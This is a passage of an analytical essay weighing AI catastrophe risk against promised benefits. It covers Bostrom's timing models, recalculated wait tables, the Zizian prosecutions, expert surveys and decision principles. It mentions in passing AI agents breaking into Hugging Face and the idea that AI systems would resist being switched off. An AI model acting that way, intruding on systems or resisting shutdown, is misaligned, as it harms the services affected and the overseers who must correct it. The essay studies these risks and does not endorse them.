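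Some of the harm does seem to come from companies racing each other. They have less time to document their data or test their products, and they need more energy than they would for smaller models. This part of the paper is the most useful to a regulator, and it would be just as true if the companies' founders had never read about transhumanism.

### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

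Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of existential risk helps companies escape responsibility for the harm they already do. A company working towards AGI can describe itself as protecting humanity's future while it sells unsafe products. If this is right, the warnings cause people to underweight the danger to those AI is hurting now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract the public. In three survey experiments, published in 2025 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

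This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It doesn't show what happens to money or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that worry may not be. A foundation that spends an extra million dollars on preventing an AI takeover can't spend it on helping people whom an algorithm wrongly denied a loan.

Climate change shows how both sides can be right. Toby Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand. Brennan argues that anyone who cares about future generations should therefore take it more seriously than other people do, perhaps seriously enough to ban air travel for a while. But Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten, a hundred times higher. Someone who accepts both figures has reason to worry more about climate change than other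 people do and still give most of their money to work on AI risk. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree more about facts, such as how dangerous AI is, than about philosophy. That seems right for climate change, but less so for harms that could never threaten humanity as a whole, such as biased software. A longtermist may rank those harms low even if she agrees with Torres about every fact.

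### "Superhuman" machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that the way people talk about AI does harm by changing how they see themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that people can call such a machine superhuman only if they think of a human being as a device for completing tasks. In her view, repeated use of the word makes that idea seem more natural and leads people to place less value on the agency and feeling it leaves out.

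Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful, unreliable systems in charge of weapons and infrastructure, but she says he could argue this without the word "superhuman".

Bengio has a reasonable defence for using the word "superhuman". It is a short way of saying that a system outperforms people at some task, which anyone warning about losing control needs to convey. People have long called calculators superhuman at arithmetic without thinking less of themselves. A machine also doesn't need feelings to be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they felt anything. Vallor also states confidently that AI systems have no inner life. Most researchers think this is likely true of the systems of 2024, but nobody can prove it.

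Vallor's argument is more persuasive about human worth than about danger. If people come to judge human beings by how many tasks they can do, those who can do fewer will seem to matter less. Eugenicists made that mistake, and successionists make it when they infer that a machine deserves our place because it is more intelligent. Vallor's exchange with Bengio can't establish whether the word "superhuman" actually encourages the mistake, which is a question for psychologists.

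### The Zizians

Torres's more alarming worry is that belief in a future paradise could be used to justify violence. If the end justifies the means and the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?"

In 2013 Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of the number of human lives still to come. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who acted on this calculation alone could justify almost any crime that seemed likely to lower the risk slightly.

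Brennan replies that longtermists generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve. Human reasoning is unreliable, so a person who concludes that mass murder would save the world is much more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. By the same arithmetic, a killing that raised the risk by the same tiny amount would mean the loss of 100 million lives, and the killer couldn't tell whether it had raised or lowered the risk. These are good reasons not to act on the calculation, but a fanatic might ignore them.

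People who worry about this often point to the Zizians, as outsiders call a small group around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. LaSota was part of the rationalist community in the San Francisco area but fell out with it, and protested outside one of its retreats in 2019. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes members as young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths.

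| Date | Who died | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A member of the group, during an attack on a landlord in California | Two members awaiting trial over the attack |
| Late 2022 | The parents of Michelle Zajko, a member, in Pennsylvania | Zajko a person of interest |
| 17 January 2025 | The same landlord | One member charged with killing him |
| 20 January 2025 | Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut charged with murder; she pleads not guilty |

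The entries for California and Pennsylvania date from January 2026 and come from The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. A month later, seven members were in jail in three states, and none of the cases had gone to trial. Three of them, LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank, faced drug, gun and trespassing charges in Maryland, where their trial had been postponed from February to June.

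Prosecutors in Vermont want the death penalty for Youngblut, who they say got out of her car during a traffic stop and fired at the agents without warning. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports that her lawyers dispute the official account of what led up to the shooting. The lawyers say the agents already knew that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa, and had decided to remove the pair from the car by force. Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) reports that Youngblut was still awaiting trial at the end of September, when the court held its first hearing in more than a year.

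Even if prosecutors prove every charge, they won't have shown that anyone killed for the sake of paradise. The deaths involve a landlord, one member's parents and a traffic stop, none of which has an obvious connection to the future of intelligence. The members held several radical beliefs and lived in an isolated group, and either fact might explain the violence as well as anything they thought about AI. The trials may clarify the motives.

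A single group also can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence. The Zizians became famous because of the killings, while people who hold similar beliefs and live quietly don't make the news. The seven defendants are closer to one observation than to seven, since they knew and influenced one another. To establish a tendency, researchers would need to compare the rates of violence among people with these beliefs and similar people without them.

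Hughes predicted in 2012 that violence was becoming more likely from transhumanists, apocalyptic Christians and secular opponents of the technology, because all of them believed that the fate of humanity was at stake. That belief is as common among people who want to stop AI as among people who want to build it, so if it can be used to excuse violence, either side can use it.

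## Weighing the chance of catastrophe against the promised benefits

People who want to build superintelligence and people who want to stop it can both claim to be saving lives. Choosing between their positions means comparing a chance of human extinction with cures for people who are dying now. Nick Bostrom has published two such comparisons, 23 years apart, and reached nearly opposite recommendations, mainly because he counted different people's lives in each.

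### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the number of people that a civilisation spread through space could support. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. For minds running on computers, he estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

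Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years (Bostrom says "over 10 million years"). A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

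This conclusion depends on counting lives that never begin as a loss, which many philosophers reject. It also leaves out the dangers that continue during a delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the annual risk that something else destroys civilisation first. If, for illustration, this background risk is 0.2 per cent a year and safety research cuts the AI risk by a twentieth each year, waiting lowers the total risk only until the AI risk has fallen to just under 4 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

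Bostrom had argued similarly at the end of his 2003 paper that someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to want faster technological development, because those people must live long enough to benefit. He works this out in detail in his second comparison.

### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure ageing and disease.

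In a simplified version of the argument with round numbers, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,000 if it went well, while failure kills everyone at once. If *x* is the risk of failure, building superintelligence gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 96 per cent. A person who counts only expected years should therefore accept a 95 per cent chance of death.

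Bostrom assumes that success would give people an average of 1,400 years of life, which is how long they would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If they would otherwise have 40 years left, the chance of a fatal catastrophe could be as high as 97 per cent before going ahead lowered their life expectancy. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

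These limits come from comparing building it now with never building it, and few people face that choice. A company or government can usually wait a year, and this changes the calculation a great deal. In the illustration, suppose that 0.8 per cent of people die each year and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Launching now saves 80 per cent of the people alive today. After a year's wait 99.2 per cent of them are still alive, so to save as many, the risk must have fallen to 19.35 per cent. The delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. (Counting the extra year that people live while they wait lowers this to about 0.55.)

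| What changes in the illustration | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 |
| The risk is 5% | 0.77 |
| The risk is 50% | 0.40 |
| Success gives 10,000 years | 0.65 |
| 2.5% of people die each year | 2.05 |
| 0.1% of people die each year | 0.08 |
| All future lives count, as in 2003 | 0.0000001 |

The length of the promised life matters most in choosing whether to proceed now or never, but it has almost no effect on whether to proceed now or next year. That second choice depends only moderately on the size of the risk. It depends more on how fast people are dying, how quickly the danger falls while they wait, and above all whether future generations count.

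### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's own model finds the best date. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the death rate after success. Safety research reduces the risk continuously at a rate *r*, so a cut of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

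and if the fraction in square brackets is below 1, the best course is to launch at once. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best wait is about eight months. Very slow progress favours launching at once, because waiting gains almost nothing. Very fast progress makes a short wait enough. Long waits are best only when the danger is high and falls fairly slowly.

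The death rate in the model is much too high. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that time.

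Putting 0.8 per cent into the same formula changes the results considerably:

| Yearly cut in the risk | 20% risk, Bostrom's death rate | 20% risk, 0.8% death rate | 50% risk, Bostrom's death rate | 50% risk, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 10.8 years | 9.4 years | 19.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
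| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The longest waits in the table are somewhat too long, because death rates among people alive now will rise as they age. But someone who cares only about existing people, and who thinks a 20 per cent risk is falling by a tenth each year, should want to wait about ten years rather than eight months, so much of the paper's apparent case for hurrying comes from one convenient assumption.

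Bostrom then adds some less important refinements. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, there is no wait. Adding people's typical dislike of gambling with their lifespans brings the wait back to 1.1 years. By this reckoning, the best policy for existing people still carries a 17.9 per cent risk at launch that they all die.

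### Hurrying first and pausing later

In the paper, Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if possible, instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years.

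Under those assumptions, the pause would cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. If developers skipped it, the risk at launch would be 20 per cent if they had hurried and 15.5 per cent if they had taken the five years. The advice to hurry is therefore good only if developers can be relied on to pause at the end, when a rival may be close behind and the rewards of launching are greatest. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause when it lacks a large lead, which is a reason to doubt that developers would pause.

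Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. In the same scenario, averaged over starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, testing lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from about 20 per cent to 17. He stresses that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several repeat Kurzweil's objections to Joy about enforcement and work moving underground. Development might also shift to the armed forces, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A brief moratorium might become permanent. A leading company that uses its lead to pause avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban with effective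 inspections would do most to keep the work from moving elsewhere, but would be the hardest to end.

All of these are possible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and one could write an equally long list for hurrying. He mentions only briefly that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research.

### Objections to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI, attacks the 2026 paper for ignoring consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and if he dies in surgery other patients are unaffected, whereas building superintelligence would put everyone at risk without letting anyone opt out.

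Delay is also imposed on some people without their consent, since a dying patient who wants to take the gamble may be outvoted. But many people see a moral difference between failing to save someone and killing them, and the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats the two as equal. Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that one can work out what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. That is true, but it means his calculation can't justify a company in deciding alone.

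A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the argument for taking a large risk in the hope of a very long life also supports cryonics. If cryonics fails, only the people who chose it lose anything.

Risk aversion weakens the case further. The 96 per cent limit assumes that 1,000 years are 25 times as good as 40. If someone thinks they are only twice as good, the limit falls to 50 per cent, and if they are only a tenth better, it falls to 9 per cent. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is full at about 70 years, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year's life for excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, but people who won't trade one month for good health may be even less willing to stake all their remaining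 time on it.

The model also assumes that everyone receives the cure. If only half the population did, the average life expectancy after success would be 520 years, and a calculation using averages would still justify a risk of up to 92 per cent, even though the other half would share the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. This holds only if they can get the treatment, a problem he left unsolved in his replies to Fukuyama.

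Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The model excludes this possibility because it assigns a positive value to life after a successful launch and counts extinction as the only failure.

Longevity research offers another route to a longer life. Bostrom says that if researchers were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, people could reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence. A critic on LessWrong complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far. He may be right, but transhumanists who want to live longer have good reason to fund that research before accepting a risk of extinction.

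### Future generations

Bostrom leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper, which startled readers who knew his earlier work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared it to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the paper's view is correct or complete, but that it may form part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia.

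Häggström says this lets Bostrom have it both ways, since he can disown the conclusion whenever someone objects. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, so the method is reasonable. But according to the introduction to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an analysis including future people "might never get done". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) headlined his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is one of the readers whose impression matters most.

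Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran the model assuming people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. That seems a modest sacrifice, and the calculation uses Bostrom's own high death rate.

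It is uncertain whether most people consider human extinction uniquely bad. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a disaster that killed 80 per cent of humanity with one that killed everyone. Fewer than a quarter of Americans who were told nothing about the future after the disaster thought extinction was uniquely bad. Among those told that survivors would have a very long and extremely good future, about three-quarters thought so.

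### What surveys say about the risk

None of the risk figures above is a measurement. The most careful attempt to collect estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, published in 2023, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated in teams for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because participants made them before ChatGPT appeared and greatly underestimated how soon AI would do well at mathematics.

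The survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different researchers saw different wordings of the rest of the question.

| What the question asked about | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19% |
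| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for AI as a whole, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. As with the same survey's dates for human-level AI, many respondents probably had no settled estimate. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive, so putting these numbers straight into Bostrom's model would overstate the risk he is modelling.

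In 2025 Severin Field reported that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. Many experts may therefore have formed an opinion on these risks without knowing one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

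The public is more worried about AI than the experts are, and less hopeful. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, 61 per cent agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. The poll result does not show how likely they thought this was, because a person can agree that something could happen while thinking it very unlikely.

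A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults came closer to the question of timing. In it, 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for tighter limits on AI. These polls are all American, so they provide little evidence of the worldwide majority that Häggström asks for.

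People who agreed on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether to delay. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right, no delay is worthwhile for people who count only existing lives, because a year's wait would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk. By the 2003 calculation, removing the same 0.38 points would justify a delay of nearly 4 million years. The surveys estimate the size of the danger, but the best date also depends heavily on how quickly research is reducing it, which forecasters could usefully estimate too.

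### Three principles for acting under uncertainty

People often turn to general principles when the numbers are this poor. One is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would reject this. Under the strong form, whoever proposes a new activity must show that it is safe before going ahead.

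The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids everything, including doing nothing, because inaction also harms people. A regulator who applied it to a new vaccine could neither approve the vaccine nor withhold it. This problem is serious when the dangers on each side are similar in size, but less so when only one side includes extinction. Bostrom would reply that everyone alive is going to die anyway.

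Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative. He begins from the freedom to innovate and asks decision-makers to use the best available science, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm. Counting those benefits corrects a real fault, because people who never receive a treatment are easy to overlook. But a transhumanist who sincerely follows the principle could reach different conclusions about superintelligence, because More's rules for setting priorities conflict. He puts immediate and better-established threats ahead of distant and uncertain ones, which favours curing disease now, but he also puts irreversible harm ahead of temporary harm, which favours preventing extinction.

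Under differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, governments and researchers would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, they might develop rapid vaccines before the tools for designing new viruses become cheap. This avoids an all-or-nothing choice about technology, and it acts directly on the speed of safety progress, one of the inputs that mattered most above. In the version of Bostrom's model that includes risk aversion, a risk that starts at 20 per cent is still 17.9 per cent at launch if safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, but 4.1 per cent if research halves it each year.

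The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings, partly to make AI safer. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which helped start the present race. The principle is still the most useful of the three for superintelligence, because someone can support faster safety research whatever they think about the odds. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a finished model.

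### Steps of a balanced assessment

The two Bostrom papers and the objections to them suggest a procedure for judging any technology that might be both very good and very dangerous:

1. **Name the actual choice.** Comparing "now" with "never" can justify almost any risk, so include waiting a year, building something narrower and releasing it to fewer people.
2. **Say whose lives count before doing the arithmetic.** Someone unsure whether future people count should do the calculation both ways and report both answers.
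3. **Count what forgoing the technology would cost.** This means the people who would die or suffer during the delay, less those whom other treatments would save. It also includes any danger that the technology would have reduced.
4. **Ask who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.** An average can hide a group that shares the danger and receives nothing.
5. **Estimate the danger as a range, and include disasters short of extinction.** Give the source of each figure and the exact question that produced it.
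6. **Estimate how much a delay would reduce the danger.** A pause in which nobody does safety research or testing gains very little.
7. **Count what the restriction itself would cost,** including enforcement and any work that moves to less careful places.
8. **Check what people could undo.** A temporary pause is easier to reverse than extinction, but a permanent ban may not be, and a delay can't be reversed for those who die during it.
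9. **Find the inputs that would change the decision, and say in advance what evidence would settle them.** Then set a date to look again.

These steps are easier to follow for embryo editing than for superintelligence. The proposed ten-year moratorium would deprive few couples of a healthy child, while a mistake would harm particular children and perhaps their descendants. Researchers could use that time to find out whether the tools are safe. With superintelligence, both waiting and failing could harm everyone alive, and no one has a good estimate for the sixth step.
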